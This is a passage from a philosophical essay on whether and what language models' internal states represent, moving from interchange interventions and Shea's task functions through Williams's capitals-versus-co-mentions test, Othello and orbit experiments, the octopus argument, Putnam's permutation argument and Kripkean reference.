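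Geiger and colleagues hold that a match provides a good explanation only if it helps predict what the system will do in new circumstances. Suppose a child can do the task with shapes and faces. If she does it by judging each pair and comparing the judgements, she should also manage with a pair of arrows, provided she can tell up from down. For networks, they cite experiments by Jing Huang and others, in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how a language model would handle unfamiliar versions of a task. For instance, a model that checks whether a price lies between two numbers should do so in the same way for Canadian dollars and Turkish lira.

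Sutter and colleagues' results support this requirement, but they also show that the choice of new cases matters. The maps for the Pythia models did well on test sentences left out of training, even when the models had random weights. Scores were low when the test sentences contained only new names, so an ordinary held-out test would have missed the problem. Geiger and colleagues also say that Sutter and colleagues found the required maps strikingly difficult to learn. This is true for an algorithm that stores the first item unchanged, where all the maps scored about 50%, but not for the sentences about Juana and Kristi.

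Generalisation is a sensible standard for choosing between maps, but it is less suited to defining what makes a system use one of its states. Whether a network responds to a state does not depend on anyone's need to predict its behaviour on new inputs. Geiger and colleagues come closer when they say that the algorithm's variables should correspond to vehicles "native to how the system works". In the circuit above, the output reads D₂ and not D₁, which is a fact about the circuit itself. For a large network, however, nobody has a general definition of "native" that is less restrictive than "linear" but stricter than "reversible".

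### More than one algorithm for one network

Several algorithms may still fit a network after the maps are restricted. According to Sutter and colleagues, Maxime Méloux and others showed in 2025 that more than one algorithm can match the same network, and that one algorithm can match different subspaces of it. Some of the matching algorithms are compatible. For example, an algorithm that checks the left pair and then finishes the task in a single step also matched Sutter and colleagues' networks well at the earlier layers, but it is a less detailed description of the algorithm that checks both pairs. In contrast, the circuit that copies D₂ and the algorithm that compares two results are incompatible accounts of what computes the answer.

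Non-uniqueness also affects whether a network can misrepresent anything. Suppose a network treats one pair of different items as the same and therefore gives a wrong answer. If it is imperfectly implementing the ordinary equality algorithm, its state for that pair is mistaken. But another algorithm, with an exception for that pair, fits the network exactly, and under that algorithm the state is correct. Geiger and colleagues conclude that misrepresentation seems to depend on preferring some algorithms over others that fit better. They suggest that the preferred algorithm might be simpler, or might be one towards which the system tends to correct itself, but the interchange score measures neither of these properties.

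Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) are more optimistic in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that a network contains a unique ideal explanation of its own behaviour, made up of the computations it performs on the representations it has learned. A researcher's explanation is "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that the intermediate states it describes match the network's activations at each layer; giving the same outputs is not enough.

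A statement such as "the left pair is the same" is not a list of numbers, so checking whether it "matches" an activation vector requires a map, and if any map is allowed, the theorem applies again. Requiring the explanation to reproduce the activations themselves removes the need for a map, but the explanation may then be hardly simpler than the network. Even if the ideal explanation is unique, researchers would still need a way to tell when they had found it, and a perfect interchange score under an unrestricted map is not enough to show that.

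## Deciding what the structure is about

Suppose interventions showed that a language model compares its vectors for two cities to work out which is further north. The arrangement of the vectors would then affect its answers, but it would still match at least two things: the cities' locations and the patterns in how people write about them. Neighbouring cities tend to come up in similar sentences, so an arrangement that fits the locations will usually fit the writing patterns fairly well, and vice versa. Seeing the answer change when we move the vector for Lyon cannot show which match matters, because the edit usually affects both.

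The two interpretations differ on what counts as a mistake. Many people wrongly place Reno east of Los Angeles. If a model does the same, its vector for Reno is wrong as a representation of where the city is, but may be exactly right as a representation of how people write about it.

This is Williams's worry about by-products. The match with geography may be a side effect of a match with the statistics of text. For that to happen, the model would only need to have captured some of the statistical relations among important groups of words, not memorised its training text.

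### The disjunction problem

Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem is a similar difficulty for causal theories. If dogs usually cause a certain state in an animal's brain, but a fox in poor light sometimes causes it too, the content "dog, or fox in poor light" fits the causes better than "dog", because it makes the state accurate every time. Collecting more cases doesn't help, since one can add each new misfire to the list of things the state is about.

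A theory that counts only what causes the state under good conditions must define those conditions without appealing to whether the animal identifies dogs correctly. Good lighting also doesn't rule out the image on the animal's retina as what the state represents, since the image causes the state at least as reliably as the dog does.

Structural theories have the same problem. If a model's arrangement fits the world map everywhere except at Reno, Newman's construction guarantees that some other structure fits that arrangement exactly. So if states were always about the structure that fits them best, they could never misrepresent anything.

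### Shea's task functions

Nicholas Shea's answer, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), is that a state's content depends on which correspondence explains the system's success at its tasks. This helps only if one can identify the tasks without already assuming what the states mean, so Shea looks at the system's history. An outcome counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to create or maintain the disposition that produces it. Three processes can stabilise a disposition in this way:

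- **Evolution.** Animals that tend to find food leave more offspring, so the tendency spreads.
- **Persistence.** An animal that finds food stays alive, and its tendency to look for food survives with it.
- **Learning.** Feedback strengthens behaviour that has led to good results.

If such a process has stabilised an outcome, and the system can produce that outcome in a range of circumstances, then producing it is one of the system's task functions. Landau and Keren note that, on Shea's theory, functions can also come from design.

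Frogs snap at small, dark, flying things. Williams explains that this disposition lasted because those things were usually flies, which are nutritious. A frog that catches a small, dark, flying pellet has therefore failed. Williams also imagines that distances among states of a frog's brain happen to match distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy. The brain might be sensitive to the distances among its own states, but the asteroids would not explain why frogs get fed.

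The same reasoning helps with the dog and the fox. Suppose the animal runs away whenever it is in the state, and this habit lasted because it saved the animal's ancestors from dogs. If foxes are no danger to it, running from one wastes energy. A mistake explains the waste if the state means "dog", but not if it means "dog, or fox in poor light", because then the state was correct.

However, history does not determine which of two properties matters if they always occurred together. If every fly that frogs caught was nutritious, the frogs' history does not determine whether their task is to catch flies or food. Similarly, if the facts about cities always agreed with the statistics of text, a model's training would not determine which of the two its states are about.

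A theory that relies on history also has an odd consequence for things that have no history. In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance creating an exact duplicate of a human being. This "Swampman" would behave as the original would, for example by walking to the original's house. But if content depends on evolution, his brain states are about nothing. As Landau and Keren report, Shea accepts that Swampman's states would have no settled content at first, but says they could acquire it once he had interacted with his surroundings, learned from feedback and built up a record of success.

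This allows language models to represent things without having evolved. But a model could also be like Swampman. Suppose someone fills a file with random numbers that happen to match a trained model's weights. The file would produce the same answers as the trained model, but on Shea's theory its states would at first be about nothing. If its weights never changed, it could not acquire content through learning, but it might through persistence, if people kept the file because its answers were useful. Anyone who thinks that both files must represent the same things needs a theory that does not depend on history.

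### Harding's three criteria

Shea developed his theory mainly for animals. In 2023, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed criteria that researchers could apply to language models. As Yetman presents them, they concern a system's activations, a property of its input and a task:

1. **Information.** The activations carry information about the property.
2. **Use.** The system uses that information to perform the task.
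3. **Misrepresentation.** It must be possible, at least in principle, for the activations to misrepresent the property for some input.

Suppose the property is grammatical number. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should continue with "are", because the subject is plural. To test for information, a researcher can check whether a probe recovers "plural" from the activations. To test for use, she can remove the information about number and see whether the model chooses the wrong verb more often. To test for misrepresentation, she can edit the activations until the probe predicts "singular" and check whether the model continues with "is". As with moving a city to a particular wrong place, this specific error would be more informative than a drop in performance.

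*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) includes close counterparts of the first two criteria in its account of belief but treats the third as redundant for its purposes. Yetman rejects the third criterion as part of a general account. He takes Harding's motivation to be that correct representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure, and he gives two cases in which they don't. Someone who always lines up an accurate map of Toronto back to front will reliably get lost. A map that is wrong about everything except the highways is good enough for a driver who stays on them.

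Both cases show that success depends on how a system uses a representation as well as on the representation's accuracy. But they are not counterexamples to the criterion, which requires only that misrepresentation be possible. The accurate map could have been wrong, and the highway map is wrong about most streets. Yetman also objects that knowledge is a representational state that cannot be false. A defender of Harding could reply that the belief involved could have been false, in which case it would not have been knowledge.

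Yetman does not need the criterion because he is not trying to settle whether models represent cities or text. Possible errors are important evidence on that question, since the two answers differ mainly in which of a model's states would be mistaken.

Yetman also objects that Harding's criteria make representation relative to a task. A map of Toronto helps explain how its owner gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, and also how she gets between any two other points. If the map represented streets only relative to one trip, we would lose this general explanation. Yetman therefore ties representation to all behaviour related to the thing represented. He grants that relativity to a task is not a serious fault given Harding's more practical aims.

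One could meet this objection by treating all the trips as a single task, finding one's way around Toronto. A more difficult problem is who decides what the task is. Williams points out that Harding is content to stipulate it. This does little harm in the case of grammatical number. But a researcher who stipulates that a model's task is to answer geography questions has largely decided that its states are about places, and one who stipulates that the task is to predict text has largely decided that they are about words.

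### What counts as success for a language model

Williams uses Shea's theory to identify the model's task without stipulating it. A model that completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" could be answering a question about Poland or predicting the most likely next word. Ordinarily, "Warsaw" is the right output for both tasks.

Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków. Nobody retrains the model, and for a short while most people have not heard the news and still write that the capital is Warsaw. Answering "Warsaw" is now a failure if the model's task is to name the capital, but still a success if its task is to predict what people write.

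Williams decides between these descriptions by looking at how training stabilised the model's dispositions. Pretraining rewards the usual continuation of a sentence even when the result is false, so if a model has only been pretrained, its task is to produce probable text.

Many models receive further training based on human ratings. If developers ask reviewers to judge whether answers are helpful and honest, reviewers can rate an answer lower because it is false. Williams argues that a model trained this way can acquire the task of giving answers that are true and appropriate in meaning, because the truth of earlier answers helped produce its current dispositions.

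The argument about ratings is less secure than the one about pretraining. Reviewers can reward only what they believe, and those who had not heard about Kraków would keep preferring "Warsaw". One could say that training stabilises answers that convince reviewers, whether or not they are true. Williams could reply that reviewers know many facts, so truth often explains why an answer convinced them, just as the presence of flies explains why snapping at dark things benefited frogs. But a frog gets no food from a dark pellet, whereas a reviewer rewards a convincing false answer as much as a true one.

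The account also allows a state's content to change while the state stays the same. Training on ratings might change what counts as success for the model while leaving its vector for "Poland" almost untouched. The vector could then go from being about words to being about a country. Those who dislike Shea's verdict on Swampman will probably dislike this implication too.

However, knowing a model's task does not settle what its internal structure represents. A model whose only task is to predict text might still use information about the world as an intermediate step. For example, to continue a passage written by someone who is bad at geography, it might start from Poland's actual capital and then adjust its answer away from the truth. Or it might go straight from the word "Poland" to the city names that usually appear with it. A model whose task is to give true answers could also use either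 information about the world or word associations.

### Separating capitals from co-mentions

Williams proposes an experiment to tell these methods apart. Researchers would adjust the model's activations to match the real-world structure more closely, and separately to match the statistical structure more closely. The adjustment that improved performance more would indicate which correspondence the model exploits. They could also weaken each match and see which change reduces performance more. The experiment works only if the two structures differ somewhere. Williams suggests Australia and Nigeria, where people probably mention Sydney and Lagos more often than the capitals, Canberra and Abuja.

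As an invented example, take ten countries: Poland, France, Japan, Egypt, Peru, Kenya, Greece, Chile, Australia and Nigeria. Suppose the city that appears most often with each country in the training text is its capital, except for Australia (Sydney) and Nigeria (Lagos). A model that had learned only which city appears most often with each country would still name eight of the ten capitals correctly, so 80% accuracy would be poor evidence that it represents capitals.

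Now suppose that researchers test a pretrained model on ten passages about each country, and count how often its top prediction is the word that actually came next. They then move each country's vector towards the one that would best fit its capital, and in a separate run towards the one that would best fit its most co-mentioned city:

| Condition | Eight countries where the two cities are the same (80 passages) | Australia and Nigeria (20 passages) | All ten countries (100 passages) |
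|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 64 | 12 | 76 |
| Moved towards the capital | 68 | 17 | 85 |
| Moved towards the most co-mentioned city | 68 | 7 | 75 |

The two edits are the same for the first eight countries, so their results must be too. The difference between 85 and 75 therefore comes entirely from Australia and Nigeria. These results would favour the view that the model exploits a correspondence with capitals. If the 17 and the 7 were swapped, the results would favour co-mentions.

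Two countries are not enough, however many passages the researchers use for each. If the result for each country were equally likely to favour either hypothesis by chance, both results would favour capitals a quarter of the time. With five countries, all five results would do so only one time in 32. The researchers could look for more test cases among countries like Turkey, Canada and Brazil, where the capital is not the largest city, but they would have to check the co-mentions in the training text.

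The result also depends on the choice of passages. Moving the vector towards Canberra would almost certainly help if every passage ended with "the capital of Australia is", but moving it towards Sydney might help instead if every passage were about someone flying to Australia for a holiday. For a model whose task is to predict text, the passages should resemble the mix of contexts in ordinary writing. If the model was trained on ratings, the researchers should count true and appropriate answers rather than likely words. The two scoring methods give different results only if some passages have a likely but false continuation, so the test should include such passages as well as countries like Australia.

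A model might also contain both structures, in different layers or along different directions. Williams predicts only that, if the model relies on actual capitals, strengthening that match should help more in at least one layer. Researchers who search many layers for such a result would need to allow for the number of comparisons, as they do when searching for the highest similarity score.

Existing experiments resemble this one but don't make the crucial comparison. Chen and colleagues moved city vectors towards and away from their true coordinates, but did not try to strengthen or weaken a match with the statistics of city names. Williams also objects that Chen and colleagues scored their models, which had no training on human ratings, by whether the answers were true rather than probable. This may have made little difference, since people who write that a city is in some country usually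 name the right one. The missing comparison matters more. Merullo and colleagues showed that adding a vector could turn some countries into their capitals, but this does not show whether the model was tracking capitals or words that often occur together.

In the abstract of the version published in *Mind & Language*, Williams calls it "a live empirical possibility" that models trained only on text meet the requirements for representing the real world. He says that establishing this would require carefully ruling out the possibility that the models represent only something more modest, such as the statistics of words.

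### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

Different structures can also explain the same success in predicting planetary motion. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later derived this from a law of gravitation that also applies to many other problems. A network that predicts a planet's next position could be continuing a curve, as Kepler might have done, or calculating the force on the planet.

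In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out what a trained network represents by testing how it learns something new. Every learning system has an inductive bias, a tendency to extrapolate from limited data in some ways rather than others. If a network has learned that the world has certain states, its extrapolations should depend on those states. An ordinary probe cannot test this because it doesn't show which of the decodable properties the network uses.

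Their method is easiest to explain with Othello, another of their test cases. Two different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. The researchers give every board a random label, 0 or 1, adapt the network to a small set of labelled games, and record its predictions for other games. They repeat this with new random labels and compute two scores:

respecting state = P(same prediction | same board)

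distinguishing state = 1 − P(same prediction | different boards).

A network that always predicted 0 would score 1 for respecting state but 0 for distinguishing state. One that tracked the boards perfectly would score 1 for respecting state and about 0.5 for distinguishing it, because two boards' random labels match half the time. The scores depend only on whether two boards are the same, so they don't change if the network encodes discs as its own and its opponent's instead of black and white.

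The networks that Vafa and colleagues tested tended to treat boards with the same legal moves alike. This is consistent with the earlier experiments in which editing the board inside Othello-GPT changed its predictions, because a network could use the board to find the legal moves and then rely mostly on those moves when learning a new task. The finding shows that a usable board inside a network may have less influence on new learning than one would expect.

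For planetary motion, they trained a transformer on simulated solar systems, in sequences of 1,000 observations of where the planets and the sun were. According to a later reply by Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, the network was about the size of GPT-2 and its training data contained 20 billion tokens. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not encountered before. Vafa and colleagues then trained it further on a small set of examples to predict the force on a planet at each point. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to

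m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them.

The network predicted the forces badly. Vafa and colleagues used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, to find the law that its predictions followed. The formula looked nothing like Newton's, and different samples of solar systems gave different formulas. They conclude that the network had learned a collection of rules of thumb rather than one law. They also report that networks with a stronger bias towards the right states did better when adapted to tasks that depend on those states.

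Liu and colleagues accept that the network did not learn Newton's laws, but attribute this to how its data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each about two million kilometres wide, and made each interval a separate token. At the start of training, the vectors for neighbouring intervals are no more alike than those for distant ones. After training, Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe that recovered position from these vectors with an R² of about 0.86, enough to preserve the rough shape of an orbit but not its details. A network that represents a planet's distance from the sun inaccurately will have trouble computing the force between them.

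They tested this explanation on a simpler problem, with small transformers that predicted points on a sine wave. The unexplained part of the position followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V¹·³³ / D¹·¹⁵,

where V is the number of intervals and D the number of training tokens. Halving the number of intervals therefore reduced the unexplained part by a factor of about 2.5. Using continuous coordinates avoids the problem altogether, but small errors then accumulate from one prediction to the next. Liu and colleagues reduced this accumulation by adding noise to the earlier positions during training.

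Liu and colleagues also varied how many earlier positions the network could use. Under Newton's laws, if the time steps are short, a planet's next position depends only on its present position and the one before. They report that transformers with a long context fitted an ellipse to the whole trajectory, while those restricted to the recent past developed internal representations of force. They call the first kind of network Keplerian and the second Newtonian. Their orbits involved one planet and a fixed sun, so it is uncertain whether the same changes would work for the more varied solar systems in the original experiment.

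If Liu and colleagues are right, two networks can perform the same task and learn from the same kind of data but still exploit different structures. Shea's theory can allow for this, because it ties content to the correspondence that explains each system's success, and the task only narrows down the candidates. It would be a mistake to infer that a network represents forces because its predictions are accurate, or that transformers cannot represent forces because one network failed to.

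The test with forces is also limited, because it measures what a network readily learns from a few new examples, which is not quite the same as what it already represents. A network might use information about forces to predict orbits but not to learn the new task. Ruling this out would require finding and changing a state that seems to encode force.

### Is the structure that of language?

In *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, Ladyman and Nefdt argue that language models capture some of the "modal structure" of language, which is roughly the facts about what is possible, likely or necessary in a language, whatever their causes. For example, an English verb has to agree with its subject even when other nouns come between them. They cite a 2016 study by Tal Linzen and colleagues, in which a trained network correctly predicted whether the verb should be singular or plural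 99% of the time, and 82% of the time when up to four misleading nouns came between subject and verb.

A model can capture such regularities without capturing the mechanism that produces them. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the positions of the planets quite accurately although it put the Earth at the centre. Ladyman and Nefdt suggest that language models, considered as models of language, may lie between Ptolemy's system and Kepler's. These models describe how people use language but don't yet explain how the human mind produces it.

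This would rival Williams's hypothesis only if the models captured nothing but language. Ladyman and Nefdt reserve judgement about whether that is so, noting that the structure of language may itself contain information about other things, such as reasoning. Their evidence about grammar also has little bearing on vectors for cities, since a network could represent grammatical number in one set of directions and geography in another.

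In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant objects to the idea that language models represent the structure of natural language. A language may not have one well-defined structure, and developers select training text by standards of quality that favour some ways of writing over others. The models also learn much that is not part of any language, such as the fact that astronomers removed Pluto from the list of planets in 2006. A person can speak perfect English without knowing this. Ruyant concludes that whatever a whole model resembles must be a mixture of linguistic rules, facts, habits and the aims of its designers.

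This is a good objection to the claim that a model as a whole represents only a language. It doesn't show that particular states fail to represent particular things. If anything, the example of Pluto makes it more plausible that some states represent facts about the world.

### Do users or makers fix the target?

Another proposal is that models represent whatever people use them to represent. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, distinguishes a functional sense of "representation", in which an internal state affects what a system does, from a relational sense, in which a model stands for a target, as a scale model stands for a bridge. He argues that neural networks plainly represent things in the relational sense, because their users take the inputs and outputs to denote features of some target. In a network for analysing basketball players, for example,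 the inputs might stand for height and weight and the output for points per game.

Duede thinks this gives us no general reason to believe that the units between input and output represent anything in particular. He compares such networks to highly idealised scientific models, in which most parts have no counterpart in the target. He argues partly that the networks are too opaque for anyone to examine the relation directly. The Othello experiments, in which researchers could edit single squares, suggest he is too pessimistic about at least some networks.

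Ruyant objects that if users alone decided what something represents, they could never misuse it. Someone who tries to find her way around Brussels with a map of Lisbon is using the wrong map, not an inaccurate map of Brussels. He prefers to say that norms of appropriate use determine the target, and that the makers of a language model establish these norms when they select its training text and fine-tune it. On his view, a language model represents a class of appropriate texts, and someone who talks to a chatbot is using the model to imagine how an appropriate conversation would go.

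Ruyant gives several reasons to think that the target is text rather than the world. One is that tokens often stand for fragments of words, such as the "und" in "undesired", which don't correspond to anything in the world. But the individual letters in an atlas don't correspond to places either, and the atlas is still about places. Another reason is that developers train the models on text, not on direct data about the world. Ladyman and Nefdt's discussion of cosmology suggests a reply. Astronomers build statistical models of data from telescopes, and it would be wrong to deny that these are models of the universe merely because the data came through an instrument.

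What a whole model represents to people is also different from what its internal states represent within it. Suppose one person uses a language model to learn geography and another uses it to study popular misconceptions about geography. If users fixed the content of internal states, the vector for Reno would be wrong for the first person and right for the second, even though the later layers respond to it in the same way. Letting users fix the content may be acceptable for the model's printed answers, which people interpret, but it poorly explains how the model arrives at them.

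Ruyant's own proposal is easier to combine with Williams's than it first appears, because Ruyant's standards for appropriate texts include factual ones. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków, an answer that named Warsaw as the capital would no longer meet those standards, even though neither Polish nor English had changed. A model might therefore need states that are about capitals to produce appropriate texts, even if the model as a whole represents only texts.

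## From internal structure to reference and truth

Suppose a language model prints "Lyon lies north of Marseille". Experiments on its activation vectors might show that one of them is about Lyon and helped to produce the sentence. Whether the printed word "Lyon" refers to the city is a further question, and on some theories of reference the vectors are irrelevant to it. Other theorists hold that a model trained only on text could not learn what its words mean, whatever its vectors look like.

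### The octopus argument

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and linked by a telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. In time it can predict B's replies accurately. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

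Small talk goes well, because the replies only have to fit the conversation. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus has to fall back on what B used to write in reply to similar messages, such as "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to offer. The story supports an argument in four steps:

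1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic forms, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and something outside language.
2. A language model learns only by predicting strings, so it receives only forms.
3. Forms alone do not contain enough information to learn how they relate to anything outside language.
4. So a language model cannot learn meaning.

Step 1 covers two relations. One pairs each expression with its conventional meaning, which stays the same across contexts. The other pairs it with the communicative intents a speaker can use it to convey. When a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the listener has to work out that the photographer wants them to put a hand inside their coat, because the conventional meaning of "Napoleon" doesn't include that. Bender and Koller define understanding as retrieving the intent, and claim that a model trained on form can learn neither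 relation.

Step 2 concerns models trained only on text. Many current models also learn from images and human ratings, so the argument does not directly apply to them. As Goldstein and Levinstein point out, sceptics who win the argument about text-only models may have shown very little. The argument also depends little on how models respond to the bear example. When Bender and Koller described the emergency to GPT-2, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Later chatbots do much better, but this does not refute the argument, because a model might give good advice about bears by recombining what people have written about them.

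Most of the dispute is about step 3. Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view on whether the octopus represents the catapult. The octopus carries information about the catapult, since it can predict what A and B will write, but the story doesn't specify whether it has internal states with the right structure and causal role. But they reject the claim that it is impossible for the octopus to represent the catapult. Scientists infer the existence of things too small to see from the patterns those things produce, and a clever octopus could similarly form hypotheses about what kind of world would produce such messages.

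They cite a 2024 study by Adam Shai and others, who trained transformers on sequences of symbols. The process that produced the symbols was always in one of several states, which affected the next symbol but which the networks never observed. The networks' activations came to encode how probable each hidden state was, given the symbols so far. The activations even had the geometry that the theory of optimal prediction requires, which in some cases was a fractal. A network can therefore recover the structure of a source from its output. But these hidden states, unlike coconuts, are defined entirely by their role in producing symbols. The octopus would have to work out that the source contains coconuts, and not just something that plays the same role in the messages.

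### Matching words with things

Anders Søgaard, a computer scientist and philosopher, answers that the text does contain the missing information. People write about the world they live in, so words for similar things tend to occur in similar contexts, and the arrangement of a model's word vectors partly resembles the arrangement of the things. If the two arrangements are alike enough, an algorithm can match words to things without any labelled examples. Researchers have matched the vocabularies of different languages by aligning their word vectors.

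For example, suppose a crate of uncaptioned photographs sinks to the octopus's sea bed. The octopus sorts them by how similar they look and finds that one group is related to the others roughly as "coconut" is related to "rope", "palm" and "beach" in the messages. It could then pick out a coconut, which Bender and Koller say it cannot do. It might still have no idea what A wants, so the reply addresses only the reference of words, not communicative intent.

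Whether the reply works depends on how closely the arrangements match. The vec2vec method showed that text models can match closely enough to translate between them without paired examples. But Koepke and colleagues found that the vision and language models they tested matched mostly in broad categories. With a match that coarse, the octopus might learn to tell fruit from rope but still confuse coconuts with mangoes.

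### Brain responses to words

Søgaard also co-wrote *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (Li, Karamolegkou and colleagues, 2023), which compares word vectors with brain scans. This Li is not the one who led the Othello study. The study of brain scans used 14 models from the BERT, GPT-2 and OPT families, with between 4.4 million and 30 billion weights. The brain responses came from two existing collections of fMRI scans, one of eight people reading part of a *Harry Potter* book and one of 19 people listening to stories.

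An fMRI scanner measures blood flow, which changes too slowly to separate one word from the next. Li and colleagues therefore estimated the response to each word by taking a weighted average of the scans around it. For the models, they averaged each word's vectors over the sentences containing it. They then looked for a linear map from a person's brain responses to the model's vectors. In one version, the map could only rotate or reflect the points, as in Procrustes analysis.

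The researchers fitted the map with about 950 pairs of brain responses and word vectors, then tested it on words they had left out. A test counted as a success if the correct word was among the ten nearest to the mapped response. With the 1,291 different words in the *Harry Potter* text, guessing would succeed 0.77% of the time. Fixed word vectors from fastText succeeded 6.4% of the time, and the best language models about 25%. Scores were higher for larger models and in later layers. The same trends appeared with the recorded stories and when the researchers used RSA.

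This is good evidence that the two arrangements have something in common, since the map worked for new words and did far better than guessing. It is weaker evidence for Søgaard's reply to the octopus argument, because the researchers used hundreds of labelled pairs and the octopus has none. Allowing ten candidates is also lenient, although the researchers defend it by noting that a word's nearest neighbours are often synonyms or other forms of the same word. They acknowledge that fMRI's poor time resolution may distort the results, and that fitting a separate map for each person may let individual differences influence them.

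Brain responses are also not the things that words refer to. The participants were reading or hearing words, so the shared structure might come from how the words are used. A brain response to "Potter" cannot connect the name with its bearer, because Harry Potter does not exist. The match would support a link to the world only if the brain responses themselves had such a link and the matching parts of their structure were relevant to it.

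Li and colleagues avoid Newman's objection by specifying the relation in each space, namely which items are nearest neighbours. They add that a similarity can ground content if the system uses the distances, but their experiment does not test whether the language models do.

### Learning a mapping from a few examples

Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick used fewer labelled pairs and left the matching to the model. In a 2022 study that Goldstein and Levinstein describe, they gave GPT-3 small grids of 0s with a single 1, each labelled with the word for the 1's position, such as "left" or "north". After a few examples, GPT-3 had to name the position in a new grid.

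GPT-3 succeeded with grids of other lengths and widths. When all the examples showed northerly or easterly positions, it could still describe southerly and westerly ones. It could also adapt when Patel and Pavlick rotated the grids so that the words no longer had their usual directions. In a similar test with colours, Patel and Pavlick paired names with RGB values, and GPT-3 could use examples of reds to predict the values for blues.

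Geometry explains why so few examples might be enough. The four compass points form a square, which has eight symmetries. Matching "north" with its place on the grid leaves two of them, and matching "east" as well leaves one, so the places of "south" and "west" follow. In a three-dimensional colour space, if all the distances matched exactly, four colours not in one plane would fix the position of every other colour. Real distances match only roughly, and examples from a small region such as the reds leave a lot of room for error about distant colours.

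GPT-3 could also have remembered colour codes from web pages, which often list them beside colour names. Patel and Pavlick controlled for this by rotating the colour space, which paired the names with values that no ordinary web page would give them. A model that succeeds with a rotated space has to rely on relations among the colours. However, this evidence comes from the model's answers, so it does not show which internal states carried the relations.

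The experiment suggests that a text-only model can be close to having a link with the world, even if someone still has to supply the last few connections. Bender and Koller could object that rows of 0s and 1s and RGB values are just more form. GPT-3 learned to connect words with other symbols, which a person had chosen to stand for directions and colours. That is true, but it shouldn't count for much, because a digital camera also delivers rows of numbers, and the same ability would let a model connect colour words with a camera's output after a few examples.

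### Putnam's permutation argument

Suppose only one assignment matched a model's vectors to the world, so that no examples were needed to find it. Hilary Putnam's permutation argument, from *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), suggests that this would still not settle what the model's words refer to.

Take any interpretation of a language that assigns an object to each name and a set of pairs to each relation word. Let π be a permutation, which replaces each object with an object in such a way that none is used twice or left out. Now reinterpret the language:

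- A name that referred to x now refers to π(x).
- A relation word that applied to x and y now applies to π(x) and π(y), and to no other pairs.

Every sentence keeps its truth value. For example, let π swap Lyon and Lille and leave Marseille and Paris alone:

| Sentence | Cities the names now refer to | Does the new relation hold? | Truth value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lille lies north of Lyon" | Lyon, Lille | Yes, because Lille really lies north of Lyon | True, as before |
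| "Paris lies north of Lyon" | Paris, Lille | Yes, because Paris really lies north of Lyon | True, as before |
| "Marseille lies north of Lyon" | Marseille, Lille | No, because Marseille does not lie north of Lyon | False, as before |

If an interpretation only has to make the right sentences true, then "Lyon" could refer to Lille. Putnam constructed reinterpretations that also preserve the sentences' truth values in every other possible world. In his best-known example, "cat" now applies to cherries and "mat" to trees, yet "A cat is on a mat" is true in exactly the same circumstances as before.

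A structural match excludes this only relative to a particular relation in the world, and the structure of the vectors does not determine which relation that should be. If the relation is "lies north of", only one of the 24 ways to assign the four vectors to the four cities preserves their order from south to north, so an assignment that swaps Lyon with Lille does not fit. But Putnam also reinterprets "lies north of". The four cities can be put in 24 different orders, each of which is a relation, and the vectors match each one in exactly one way.

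A researcher who compares vectors with latitudes chooses the relation herself. Her choice is enough for her purposes, since nobody would propose the scrambled order as a hypothesis about a language model. But explaining why the model's own words refer to Lyon requires a reason, independent of her choice, for picking real latitude over the scrambled order. One candidate is a causal link, since Lyon's actual position affected what people wrote about it. Another is exploitation, since real latitude might explain why the model gives good answers.

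Putnam anticipated the causal proposal and replied that one can reinterpret the word "cause" too. Many philosophers think this misses the point, because if a causal connection fixes reference, it does so whether or not anyone describes it. If they are right, structure can escape the permutation argument, but only when combined with causes or use.

### Finding a mapping and referring

Archaeologists can date a wooden beam by comparing its sequence of wide and narrow tree rings with a long reference sequence from other trees. The beam may fit in only one place, even if none of its rings was labeled beforehand. But a ring that grew in 1540 does not refer to 1540, and a ring that is unusually narrow because of a drought is not an error.

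An outside observer could therefore find the right mapping without the system's own words referring to anything. Søgaard's argument threatens step 3 of the octopus argument, the claim that the information is missing. Showing that a model refers to things also requires a reason to think that its words are more like human words than like tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age without referring to it.

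The experiments differ in whether the researchers or the model did the matching. In the brain study, the researchers calculated the rotation, and the language models did not use it. In Patel and Pavlick's study, GPT-3 extended the mapping to new cases by itself. An octopus that could sort coconuts from mangoes after someone had shown it a rope and a palm tree would have an ability of its own, which we would naturally explain by what it had learned from the messages. GPT-3's result is relevant evidence on theories that tie reference to such abilities, but on other theories the words may have referred before anyone tried the experiment.

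### Reference through a community

Most people who use the name "Einstein" know little physics, and some believe he invented the atomic bomb, but they still refer to Einstein. Saul Kripke used cases like this to argue that a name refers through a historical chain, in which someone first gives the name to a person or thing and others pick it up from earlier users. On this view, speakers can refer to the bearer of a name even if they know little about it or have false beliefs about it.

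As Millière and Buckner explain, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this account to language models. A model's training text contains names that people used to refer to things. If the model counts as a member of the linguistic community, its uses of "Lyon" can continue the chain back to the city, regardless of which of its vectors are near each other.

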